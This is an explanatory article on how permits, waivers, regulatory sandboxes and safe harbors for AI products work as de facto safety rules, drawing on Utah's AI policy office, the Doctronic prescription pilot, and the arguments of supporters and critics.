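# When rules written to speed AI deployment end up functioning as safety rules

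## How permission to deploy comes with conditions attached

A facilitating measure is a legal tool meant to let a product reach its users sooner. The usual kinds are permits, waivers, exemptions, regulatory sandboxes and safe harbors. Governments have used all of them to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into use, for instance in driverless cars and in software that handles prescriptions. In return, the company usually accepts conditions, which are duties it must meet to obtain or keep the permission or legal protection. It may have to let a person review the system's decisions, or tell the regulator when something goes wrong. Where no law deals directly with the safety of such a product, these conditions may be the only safety rules that cover it. Some observers think this is a workable way to develop safety rules from experience. Others think it sacrifices protection, and still others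 think the conditions hold back useful products.

The practice is much older than AI. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) searched US federal law by computer for words that lift or limit an obligation. They found about one for every five or six words that impose an obligation. They believe the true ratio is higher, because the bodies of law they searched seldom include the individual waivers that agencies grant.

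### The baseline rule

Every facilitating measure has a baseline rule, which would apply if the measure did not exist. The baseline may be a ban, a licence requirement or no specific restriction. In British finance, it is a ban that firms can avoid by getting a licence. A firm that provides financial services without authorisation commits a criminal offence, as Ferguson (2016) noted in a presentation on the work of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. By contrast, a company that sells software for writing wedding speeches needs no permission, though the general law of contract, fraud and negligence still applies.

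Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits on a spectrum between exemption, where the legislature lets anyone carry out an activity without permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get permission. They define a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, authorised by statute and open to review in court, to do what the statute would otherwise prohibit. Under a specific permit, the activity stays prohibited until the agency approves one applicant's project. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and the activity stays lawful until the agency withdraws its approval.

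### What each instrument lifts, and for whom

A permit lifts a prohibition. A waiver or exemption is narrower, because an agency excuses a specific applicant from a specific rule, usually with conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has waived particular drone rules for operators who proposed another way of flying that the agency found just as safe.

The terms for regulatory relief are not settled. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) defines a "waiver" as relief that Congress expressly authorised and an "exemption" as relief authorised only by implication, but acknowledges that agencies use both words in various ways. Coglianese and colleagues focus less on the label than on what the decision does. They distinguish relief granted to one party after a rule is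 in place from a "carveout", an exception for a whole category that lawmakers write into the rule itself. The difference matters for safety because, as Biber and Ruhl observe, an agency can attach performance conditions and demands for information to a permit, but it cannot single out a project that fits a category exemption and bring it back under supervision.

A safe harbor shields a firm from some penalty or liability if the firm meets stated requirements, but it leaves the underlying duty in place. Any firm that meets the requirements can use it without prior approval. Some safe harbors are affirmative defenses, which the firm must plead and prove after someone has accused it. Officials may not have reviewed the product before then.

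A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, with or without relief from rules. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report to the British Treasury, set out the idea of a "safe space" for trying out financial products on real customers, and the regulator opened the programme to applicants in May 2016. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) cites a World Bank count of 73 sandboxes created or announced in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020. Interest has since moved from finance to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes with an AI focus, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox.

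The term "sandbox" has no generally accepted definition, as the OECD acknowledges in *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. One reason is that a sandbox combines other regulatory tools. The FCA planned to offer new firms a restricted authorisation that covered only testing. It could also waive particular rules, or write a letter promising to take no enforcement action while the firm kept to the agreed terms. The letter worked somewhat like a safe harbor, but it lifted no rule, because the FCA planned to write one only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke none. A sandbox adds supervision during the test and some use of the results afterwards. Nabil does not count a no-action letter alone as a sandbox, because it involves no continuous supervision and does not inform the rules for other firms.

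| Instrument | What the state lifts | For whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | A prohibition on the activity | One applicant, or a whole category under a general permit | The agency can withdraw the permit, and the prohibition applies again |
| Waiver or exemption | One named rule | One named applicant | The firm can lose the relief and must then obey the rule |
| Category exemption (carveout) | A rule, for everything inside the category | Everyone who fits the category | A firm that no longer fits must obey the rule |
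| Regulatory sandbox | A prohibition, a named rule, the threat of enforcement, or nothing | Firms that the regulator selects | The regulator can end the test |
| Safe harbor | A penalty or liability, but not the duty | Anyone who meets the requirements | The firm has no shield if someone accuses it |

### How a condition comes to work as a safety rule

A firm that wants permission to deploy will accept duties in exchange for it. Coglianese and colleagues point out that agencies sometimes relieve a firm of some obligations if it accepts others that the agencies could not have imposed. A safety duty can arise this way without any legislature having voted for it.

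Some duties apply before the product reaches anyone. The FCA proposed to ask whether an idea was new, whether it offered consumers an identifiable benefit, whether the firm needed a sandbox to test it, and whether the firm had put adequate resources into understanding the regulations and reducing the risks. For a waiver, statute also required the FCA to be satisfied that complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's own objectives.

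Limits on use cap the damage if the product fails. The FCA wanted tests too small to endanger the financial system, and suggested that trials of blockchain transaction tools could be limited to sophisticated customers. The Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* similarly requires the state's contracts with AI companies to specify the number and types of users.

Human checking during the trial often happens in a review phase, a stage with a fixed level of checking that the firm leaves only after meeting a benchmark. The FCA's report contains an early sketch of such a phase for software that gives financial advice automatically. The firm would offer its platform to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The firm would then learn how its algorithm performed against human judgement. That comparison can be measured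 as an agreement rate, the share of an AI system's decisions that human reviewers would also have made. The FCA's sketch set no threshold for agreement, but a regulator who adds one has a rule for when the firm may reduce human checking.

Reporting duties give the regulator evidence to judge by. In the FCA's design, the firm and the regulator agreed on outcome measures and reporting requirements before the test, and the firm submitted a final report afterward. For the blockchain tools, the FCA envisaged daily monitoring to check whether transactions went through correctly and on time. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can also pool the information from all its permit applicants to see how widespread a harm is and where it occurs.

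The threat of revocation gives companies a reason to meet their other duties. The FCA thought it should keep the right to close a trial even after promising not to take enforcement action, and Utah's AI office may remove a company at any time and for any reason. The threat is much stronger when a permit allows something otherwise illegal, because the firm has to stop if it loses the permit, while a firm that loses a safe harbor can keep selling with more exposure to penalties or lawsuits.

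The last step is codification, in which lawmakers or regulators turn conditions once set for single applicants into a rule that binds everyone. Many measures never reach it. ACUS recommends that an agency that has approved many similar waivers consider revising the regulation. The agency does not have to do so, and The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* (2018) warns that agencies may be tempted to rely on waivers and leave the outdated rule in place. ACUS's recommendation covers rescinding a rule as well as amending it, and an agency that rescinds the rule may drop the conditions too.

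### Four tests of a condition

A duty that appears in an agreement may do a great deal for safety or almost nothing. Four questions help to tell which.

A condition should be specific enough that an outsider who reads it can say what would count as a breach. "A licensed adviser reviews every recommendation before the trade" meets this test, but "the firm will maintain appropriate oversight" is too vague.

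A condition is binding only if a firm that breaches it loses something it wants to keep, whether that is the permission, the legal shield or money. A pledge in a press release normally isn't binding in this sense, and neither is a clause that gives the regulator no power to act.

Checking whether a firm meets a condition requires someone outside the firm with access to its records and the time and skill to read them. This takes a lot of resources. The FCA expected that even writing separate authorisation requirements for each sandbox firm could use up much of its resources, and the OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical expertise to supervise complex AI systems. Publication lets other people share the work, which is one reason to support ACUS's recommendation that agencies publish a written explanation of each decision to grant a waiver, where practicable.

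The terms of a company's agreement bind only that company. If the law bans the activity, competitors who never applied are still under the ban, but if there is no rule, they can sell the same product without conditions.

A condition that does well on one test can do worse on another. Specific permits let an agency fit the terms to a single project, but Biber and Ruhl stress that this takes both sides time and money. General permits cover everyone in the category, but the agency examines each one much less closely.

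### One condition, two baselines

Much of the disagreement over conditional permission arises because people compare it with different things. In a hypothetical case, a company has software that inspects elevators through cameras and certifies them as safe, and it wants to certify 10,000 elevators this year. A state offers it an agreement that requires a licensed inspector to re-examine the first 500 elevators and the company to report every fault the software missed.

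Suppose first that state law lets only a licensed inspector certify an elevator. Inspectors would examine all 10,000 elevators without the agreement, but only 500 with it. The agreement therefore reduces protection overall, although its terms limit the loss.

Now suppose the state has no law on elevator inspection. Without the agreement, the company could have certified all 10,000 elevators without an inspector seeing any of them. The same terms now make protection tighter, because inspectors examine 500 elevators and the state learns about the missed faults.

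Real cases are more complicated, partly because a company that needs no permission has little reason to sign. The state without an inspection law would have to offer something else, probably a cap on fines or a shield against lawsuits, and people hurt in a falling elevator might then recover less than before. General liability law is also part of the baseline, and it can be hard to tell how much of it still applies. The FCA stated in a report that its no-enforcement letters did not limit a firm's liability to its customers, but an appendix to that report warned that both letters and waivers might hamper some civil claims for damages. In the EU's AI sandboxes, providers remain liable for real-world testing, according to Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

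A rule may also not be enforced as written. Coglianese and colleagues count a decision not to enforce a rule as a form of relief, because it can leave a firm in much the same position as changing the rule would. If the state with the licensing law has not pursued an unlicensed inspector in ten years, its actual baseline is closer to having no licensing rule.

The figures of 10,000 and 500 are counts of human inspections, not measures of safety. Passengers may be safer under the looser arrangement if the software finds cracks that inspectors overlook. If the software is worse than the inspectors, its mistakes will affect the 9,500 elevators that no person inspects.

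The comparison is hardest for rules that do not exist yet. Perhaps the legislature in the state without an inspection law was about to require a licensed inspector for every elevator, but dropped the bill because the agreement seemed to have dealt with the problem. The public would then have got 500 inspections under the agreement but missed the other 9,500 that the bill would have required.

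## The view that conditional permission builds safety rules

Supporters of conditional permission see it as a way to find out what safety rules a new technology needs. A government lets a few companies use the technology on agreed terms, studies what happens, and then writes general rules based on the results.

Two Utah officials have made this case at length. Zach Boyd, a mathematician at Brigham Young University, directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Margaret Busse heads the Department of Commerce, which houses it. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) reasons similarly, describing sandboxes as a learning tool for regulators, as does *Learning from Practice* (2025) from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Nabil also hopes sandboxes will help policymakers regulate in steps, using evidence. The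 idea has older roots in legal scholarship. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study what they call experimentalist governance, hold that regulation should stay provisional and change with experience.

### The aims of Utah's office

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah Studies AI Before Regulating It* lists three aims: to observe and learn, to protect the public, and to foster innovation. Learning takes priority because the office thinks the state cannot regulate what it does not yet understand. Protecting the public means guarding against foreseeable harms such as fraud and the misuse of personal data. The office thinks clear rules also help companies, because a firm that understands its legal duties can design its product to meet them.

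The office studies chosen topics, recommends laws and negotiates regulatory mitigation agreements with companies. Companies test their products under customised oversight while officials look for places where the state may need more regulation, according to Banta's *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (2026). One of the programme's original goals was to encourage the development of AI in the state. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed that goal to encouraging "responsible deployment".

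Busse adds a political reason. In KSL's *The trust factor*, she said that Americans are now more anxious than excited about AI, and she predicted a massive backlash if people cannot trust it. On her account, safety conditions benefit the industry as well as the public.

### Rules that come too early or too late

Lawmakers can shape a technology fairly easily early in its life, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and changing it is difficult. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

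Utah officials use social media as their example of acting too late. Boyd told Pluribus News, in its *Q&A*, that social media had grown so big that it is now very hard to govern. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Busse and Governor Spencer Cox blamed slow, fragmented policymaking for invasive data collection and for algorithms that harmed young people's mental health.

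Supporters of this view also worry about regulating too early. Boyd told Pluribus News that turning AI into a regulated industry would be premature, and that existing laws, such as those against employment discrimination, already cover many of the uses that other states want to regulate. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that experience lets regulators target the failures that actually occur. Regulators can then, it says, find the steps where AI creates clinical risk instead of treating all prescription renewals as safe or all as dangerous.

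In the hypothetical elevator case, a legislature that wrote rules before any software had inspected an elevator might require high-resolution cameras. Inspectors who re-examined the first 500 elevators the software had inspected might then find that it reads images well but misses faults a person would hear. A rule based on that trial would require someone to listen to the motor, which the legislature might not have thought of.

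Utah's officials draw on the history of social media to support a small, temporary trial, which they think gets the state involved early without committing it to a rule it may regret. Taken alone, that history could equally support passing a strict law now. Nina de Lacy, a psychiatrist who wrote a commentary with Boyd on mental health chatbots, defended the trial approach in the SCI Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*: "Adaptive regulation is not a euphemism for weak regulation."

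### What a company gives in exchange

A company usually knows much more than its regulator about how its product works and where it fails, because it built the software and holds the records of its use. The regulator can demand those records only if it has the legal authority and knows what to ask for. The company has reason to say little if it expects each admission to bring a new restriction.

Supporters think that requiring permission changes this incentive. A company interested in AI for mental health told TechBuzz News (2024) that it saw Utah's programme as the opposite of the usual arrangement, because telling the state more gave it a better chance of shaping policy. ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, shares data with the state under its agreement, according to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*.

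Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the applicant must also show that it has the necessary expertise and money, that the product's potential benefits may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement, that it has an effective plan to monitor those risks, and that the size and length of the test suit the risks. In ordinary enforcement, by contrast, the state would have to discover and prove a violation.

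The company then accepts duties it might not otherwise have. Cox and Busse openly describe this arrangement as an exchange, in which the company gets a tailored exemption and the office sets terms for oversight, including reports on outcomes. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, agreed to report every month how often the software and human doctors reached the same decision. A general law written before anyone knew such a product was coming would probably not require that figure.

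The state's bargaining power comes from the rules already in place. Legion needed an agreement because Utah's licensing rules blocked its product. A company whose chatbot only offers emotional support may need nothing from the state. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studied mental health chatbots, it found that they fell outside the rules for therapy and that nothing required them to tell users plainly that they were not people. Utah regulated these chatbots by statute in 2025, through H.B. 452. The bargaining-power argument is therefore strongest for products that existing law obstructs and weak for risky products that are already legal.

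### From a trial to a law

A trial can teach the regulator something only if the two sides plan what they will measure. The OECD advises them to agree beforehand on what data they will collect, how they will judge success, how often they will check in, and how the trial will end. It adds that regulators can use a sandbox to test a new way of regulating as well as a new product.

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Boyd explained that one of Utah's dental pilots tests whether software that reads dental X-rays is now good enough for a hygienist to make some diagnoses without a dentist, provided that the hygienist and the software agree. The state could learn from the result whether its rule about who may diagnose is still needed in its current form.

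Because the relief is temporary, the state should eventually have to decide what comes next. Boyd told Pluribus News that when an agreement runs out, the office tells the legislature what it thinks a permanent solution would be. The law requires the office to report its findings, its agreements and any legislation it recommends to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. The office can also use what it has learned in public guidance or the terms of the next agreement.

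Utah's officials cite H.B. 452 as proof that the method works. The law restricts how companies may sell users' data and target advertising in mental health chatbots, and it creates a safe harbor for developers who follow good practice. Cox and Busse trace it to a report for which the office consulted hundreds of people. That is good evidence that studying a subject first can lead to a law, but much weaker evidence that trials can, because Cox and Busse do not credit the law to data from a mitigation agreement.

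Spain offers a more direct link between a trial and general guidance. The OECD reports that Spain's AI supervision agency published guides in December 2025 that drew on a sandbox pilot. But those guides help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which was already law, while Utah hopes to learn which duties to create.

The size of a trial also limits what a legislature can learn from it. If a product handles 1,000 cases without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to about 3,000 serious errors in a million cases. The companies that volunteer may also be unusually careful. The OECD recommends admitting a mix of firms so that the results are representative.

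### Why a contract can demand more than a law

A contract can be written for one product, while a general law has to suit every company it covers, including small ones and those with long safety records. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion's software must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. It would be hard to write a list like that for all medical software, so a general law would probably impose a vaguer duty of care.

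A contract is also quicker to change than a statute, which takes a bill and a vote to amend. Boyd thinks that if a regulator spends a year and a half on its recommendations, the industry will have moved on. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) claims "absolute authority to modify or cancel" a pilot that misses its safety benchmarks.

Utah's statute lets the office end an agreement for any reason and specifies that the company has no expectation of a property right in taking part. Courts treat a professional licence as a form of property, so American states normally have to give notice and a hearing before they take one away. A doctor accused of unsafe prescribing could keep working while contesting the case, but the office could stop an AI company's trial at once.

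These powers do not guarantee strict conditions, because an office that can tighten a contract quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly. Whether the public gains depends on how the regulator uses these powers.

### What the argument assumes

The regulator must be able to refuse an application and to end a trial that goes badly. Utah's office has the legal power to do so, but it also wants to attract companies. Boyd told Pluribus News that the state could make a new business practice acceptable in days instead of after a year of lobbying, and called this an attractive proposition. The OECD warns that companies may look for the most permissive jurisdiction, which could make a regulator reluctant to refuse them.

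The assumption would be undermined if the office reduced human checking after a company missed its benchmark, or kept renewing agreements despite poor results. It would also be undermined if companies regularly launched similar products without permission and went unpunished, because they would then have little reason to bargain. In April 2026, the office refused to suspend a prescription pilot when 11 of the 14 members of the state medical board asked it to. This is weaker evidence against the assumption, because the office's stated reason was that a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal.

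Supporters also assume that the regulator can check what companies tell it. The law requires Utah's office to audit each participant regularly, but Boyd acknowledged in the same interview that his small agency was still "learning to be regulators" and relied on unpaid outside experts. The 2026 amendments removed the office's duty to work on benchmarks and assess outcomes with participants, although it must still report outcomes to the legislature. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state was bringing in evaluators for its new round of pilots, which may give the office more help.

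The earlier monitoring would look inadequate if those evaluators found many more errors than the companies had reported, or if a serious harm first became known through a lawsuit or a newspaper after months of reassuring monthly reports.

Finally, the regulator has to publish what it learns, or other companies and lawmakers cannot use it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership recommends publishing a report at the end of each trial, as Norway's data protection authority does. It also recommends strong protection for commercial secrets, so that companies will speak freely. The two recommendations can conflict, because the details of how a product failed may be both the most useful to publish and the ones the company most wants to keep private.

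Publishing results may not be enough either. The centre warns that published lessons can go unused, and the OECD notes that turning results into better rules remains difficult even in South Korea, which has considerable experience with regulatory experiments. Agreements would undermine the case for learning by trial if they ended without a public account of their results or never led to a decision about the general rule. Utah's office used to be able to extend an agreement for only one year, but since May 2026 it has been able to grant two such extensions, so a company can operate for up to three years before the legislature has to make a decision.

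## The view that conditional permission weakens protection

Critics of conditional permission focus on the rules that a company no longer has to follow. Legislatures and regulators wrote many of those rules to prevent harm, and the critics doubt that terms negotiated with one company will protect people as well. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University who studies financial technology, makes the fullest case for this view in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025). She first set out her concerns in a 2019 article, *Regulatory Sandboxes*.

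Allen reviewed ten years of financial sandboxes and found little research on whether they had served the public. Most of the studies she found were about whether participating firms raised more money or obtained more patents. She thinks supporters assume that the new products will benefit the public and that regulators will learn enough to write better rules later. She disputes both assumptions, and thinks a government should ask whether it needs a sandbox at all before discussing its design.

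Allen's argument that generative AI made too many factual errors and had found few business uses relied mostly on evidence from 2024 and is now out of date. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the public may have more to gain from a trial than she suggested. Her objections to the way sandboxes work do not depend on that evidence.

### Protections lifted during the test

A sandbox test involves real customers, and its terms replace some of the rules that would normally protect them. Allen expects the replacements to be weaker because the company helps to write them. A company new to an industry often does not know why the industry's rules exist, so it may overlook a danger that the old rule dealt with. It may also have no reason to care about that danger. Regulators who do not understand the technology may miss the gap too, or feel unable to object.

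If she is right, regulators should tend to catch familiar dangers and miss new ones until people are hurt. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) found roughly this pattern in Canada, where securities regulators used a sandbox to oversee cryptoasset trading platforms. The regulators tended to act on risks that resembled ones they knew from traditional securities, or that had already done enough harm to attract public attention. But Sarro also credits them with reducing the most serious danger to customers, which was that a platform's managers would steal or fail to safeguard their money, so the tailored terms did give customers some protection.

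Supporters reply that people harmed in a test can still sue. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, is a good example. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic (2026) leaves patients' legal remedies against the company intact and waives no privacy or cybersecurity law. (Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.)

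This answers the complaint that patients have no recourse. But a lawsuit comes only after an injury, which a licensing rule is meant to prevent. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The division also gives up some enforcement against clinicians who are named as the prescriber but do not deal with the patient. EU regulators also cannot fine companies in the EU's AI sandboxes for breaking the AI Act if the companies follow official guidance in good faith, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

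Allen's baseline is proper enforcement of existing law. She borrows former US banking regulator Michael Hsu's distinction between accommodating a technology and "taming" it, which means making it meet existing standards even if that slows it down. Her objection is much weaker for products that no rule covers.

Allen also cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who think loosening rules makes the most sense in fields with little innovation. She points out that AI already attracts enormous investment. Utah officials could answer that the state's pilots are meant to open up medicine, where licensing rules keep out most new ways of providing care.

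### The regulator as promoter

Officials who choose a company for a trial have a reason to want it to succeed, because a failure would reflect badly on their choice. Allen worries that the regulator will become a "cheerleader", tempted to loosen the terms further and reluctant to share what it learns with other agencies. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from a company may come to see the problem as the company does. Allen calls this cognitive capture, and complicated technology makes it more likely.

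Ranchordas and Vinci (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, see the same danger in Sperimentazione Italia, an Italian sandbox open to companies in many sectors. Applicants must tell officials which rules hinder them and why those rules should be set aside. Officials therefore regularly hear arguments against the rules, while the people the rules protect have no similar role in the process.

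Ranchordas and Vinci do not treat every close relationship between regulators and industry as capture. They distinguish strong capture, in which regulation stops serving the public interest, from weak capture, in which industry influences a compromise that may still benefit the public. Telling the two apart would require looking at a regulator's decisions. An office that almost never refused an applicant, or that relaxed its terms after poor results, would show signs of strong capture.

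The evidence from Utah is mostly about tone. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described Doctronic as one of several "mission-driven companies" and quoted both co-founders praising the project. In April, the department told the state medical board that it did "not promote any private company" and had no interest in any company's financial results.

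That reply is about money, but Allen is concerned about reputation and where officials get their information, so the risk she describes remains. However, neither statement shows that the office favoured Doctronic in any decision. In April the office still had a doctor reviewing every renewal, which it probably would not have done if officials were eager to help the company expand.

The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills that "state medical boards, not commerce departments" should decide how AI enters clinical practice. Medical boards know more about the dangers, but they are not neutral either, because most of their members belong to a profession whose work the software might replace.

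### The appearance of official approval

When a regulator admits a product to a trial, customers and investors may assume that the regulator has found it safe, though the regulator may have decided only that it was worth testing. Allen notes that economists found that firms in the UK sandbox raised more money, but could not rule out that being selected had worked as a "stamp of approval".

One example is Payactiv, a company that lets workers draw wages they have earned before payday and recovers the money from their next pay cheque. In December 2020, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a sandbox order that shielded certain products from liability under the Truth in Lending Act. According to the CFPB (2022), the bureau warned Payactiv in June 2022 that it might end the order because the company's public statements wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its products.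 Payactiv then asked the bureau to end the order so that it could change its fees, and the bureau agreed.

The episode shows that a company can misuse its place in a sandbox and that a regulator can object. It may be weaker evidence of whether regulators will criticise firms they chose themselves, because the bureau had a new director by then.

Utah tries to prevent this problem by contract. Its agreement with Doctronic states that the arrangement is not an endorsement, and Doctronic may not mention it in advertising or to the media without the office's written approval. But in its news release, the state called the pilot the "first state-approved program" of its kind in the country. A patient could easily read that as approval of the software. Public Citizen's *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* also complains that the description of the programme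 blurred the difference between an AI's evaluation and a doctor's review.

The contract therefore addresses well the worry that Doctronic will advertise a false endorsement, but it doesn't address the worry about the state's own publicity. A survey asking Doctronic's patients who they think checked the software would show how confused they are.

### Rules made by private bargain

When a US agency makes a general rule, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its decision. It can skip these steps when it makes an agreement with one company. Allen argues that the company then has a large say in the terms, while the people affected may be unable to learn them, let alone object to them.

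Doctronic's agreement requires the company to follow a safety protocol from its own application. In that application, Doctronic argues that routine refills carry a lower risk and can therefore receive less regulatory scrutiny. Public Citizen disagrees in *AI Prescription Renewal is Untested, Dangerous*, insisting that renewal is "not an administrative exercise that can safely be treated as low risk".

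If Utah had published a draft for comment, the two sides could have had this argument before the launch. The state announced the agreement in January 2026, more than two months after the signing. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the office in May to support the board.

The state replies that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before the launch and that it adopted many of the changes they suggested. It has also published the agreement and invited the board to examine the pilot's data. This reasonably answers the charge that nobody with medical knowledge was involved. But the office chose whom to consult, the public could read the terms only after the parties had signed them, and the agreement requires the office to classify Doctronic's application as a protected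 record. The objection to private bargaining therefore still applies, although Utah has been more open than Italy, where Ranchordas and Vinci found that the documents authorising trials of driverless buses in Turin and delivery robots in Milan were not public.

Private bargaining can also leave similar companies with different terms. Sarro found that 19 crypto platforms in Canada were operating under individual waivers when he wrote, and that the terms sometimes varied without any public explanation. Regulators also did not always enforce the terms as written. During 2023 and 2024, they tolerated trading in stablecoins (cryptoassets designed to hold a steady value), although they had publicly suggested that the waivers did not allow it.

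Some people who favour lighter regulation share this concern. In *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020), Knight and Mitchell accept that regulation can make financial firms too cautious, but warn that relief for selected firms may be unfair to their competitors.

### Staff drawn from ordinary supervision

Tailored terms take a lot of staff time to write and monitor. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations financial inclusion office and a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. The report also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions sandbox tests raised without a live trial, often through cheaper offices that only advise companies. In one international scheme, 23 regulators handled 38 applications, and only two firms reached live testing.

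Allen also doubts that regulators learn enough from sandboxes to justify them. Companies apply to a sandbox because they want relief from a rule, so a regulator who studies them learns nothing about companies that designed their products to obey the law, or about companies that claim the law does not apply to them.

If sandboxes weaken ordinary supervision, inspections and enforcement elsewhere should decline as a sandbox grows. Allen's figures show that sandboxes are expensive, but they do not show such a decline. The charge is weaker in Utah, where the legislature created a separate office to run the programme. It still has some force there, because the division that licenses the state's health professionals also helps to monitor Doctronic.

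### A temporary deal that delays a general law

A company operating under an exemption gains customers and hires staff, and all of them lose something if the regulator ends the trial. If the company still cannot comply with the ordinary rule when the exemption expires, the regulator must either shut down a working business or extend the exemption. Allen expects regulators to extend it. Lawmakers may also feel less pressure to write a general rule, because the companies asking for one already have what they need.

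Canada's crypto regulators kept granting waivers to individual firms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. Allen believes the regulators had little choice, because the platforms could not obey the general law and enforcing it would have closed them. Sarro, who is less hostile to sandboxes, asks when regulators should have to replace individual waivers with general rules, and suggests using sandboxes to test new ways of meeting existing goals such as consumer protection. Neither can show that Canada would have written general rules sooner without the waivers.

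The CFPB also issued the Payactiv order before settling when early wage payments count as credit. In October 2021, 96 organisations and individuals, including consumer and civil rights groups, criticised the order and urged the CFPB to regulate these payments as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). When the order ended eight months later, the CFPB was still promising guidance on the question. The order had protected Payactiv for a year and a half while the question remained open for the rest of the industry, although the order may not have caused the delay.

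Allen argues that ending the Doctronic pilot will become politically harder as more patients rely on it for their medicine. Supporters can point to Utah's legal power to end the agreement at will, but that power doesn't remove the political difficulty. The SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would raise the same problem with federal rules.

Allen would prefer to change the rules for a whole industry at once. For example, a regulator could create a lighter licence for any company whose product poses little risk, which would help new companies without choosing among them. Supporters of sandboxes could reply that the regulator may need a trial to find out which products pose little risk.

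## The view that the conditions themselves are the obstacle

Other critics think conditional permission regulates too much. They object that a company still has to ask before it can launch, and that the conditions can keep a useful product from the public. Adam Thierer has made this case for many years, first at the Mercatus Center and more recently at the R Street Institute, both American think tanks that favour free markets. Drone companies make a narrower complaint, mostly that waivers are slow and expensive to get.

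### Innovation without prior permission

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) contrasts two attitudes to new technology. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, officials hold back an invention until its developers prove it will do no harm. Under "permissionless innovation", companies may experiment by default, and society deals with problems as they appear. Anyone who wants to stop an experiment must make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm.

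The two attitudes differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compares the precautionary approach to treating someone as guilty until proven innocent. Utah's law puts the burden on the company that applies for an agreement. Under Thierer's default, the company could launch unless the state showed that the risks were too great.

Thierer accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, if a careful comparison of costs and benefits supports it. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) proposed that two federal bodies oversee the safety of the most advanced AI models, and said Congress could give them more authority. He also wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating those models.

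### Why a waiver depends on a ban

A waiver is worth having only while the rule it lifts still applies to others. Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, has long suspected that governments exploit this. In a 1995 article, he argued that a government is tempted to prohibit everything so that it can allow things at its discretion, according to a review of the debate on the legal scholarship site Jotwell.

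In *Government by Waiver*, Epstein (2011) adds that companies rarely resist this power. A drug company with several applications before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unlikely to sue over one of them, because the agency could slow down the others.

Companies that already have relief may also come to favor the ban. Knight and Mitchell point out that a firm inside a sandbox gains most if few rivals can join. If the elevator company had an agreement in the state that requires licensed inspectors, it would be the only one selling automated inspections there and might lobby to keep the licensing law. Knight and Mitchell also worry that regulators will start to suspect firms outside the sandbox. Firms would then in practice have to join, and regulators would have a veto over who enters the market.

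Allen fears that temporary deals reduce the pressure for new protective laws, while these writers fear that such deals reduce the pressure to repeal old restrictive ones. Both expect companies to stop asking for a general rule once they have their own relief.

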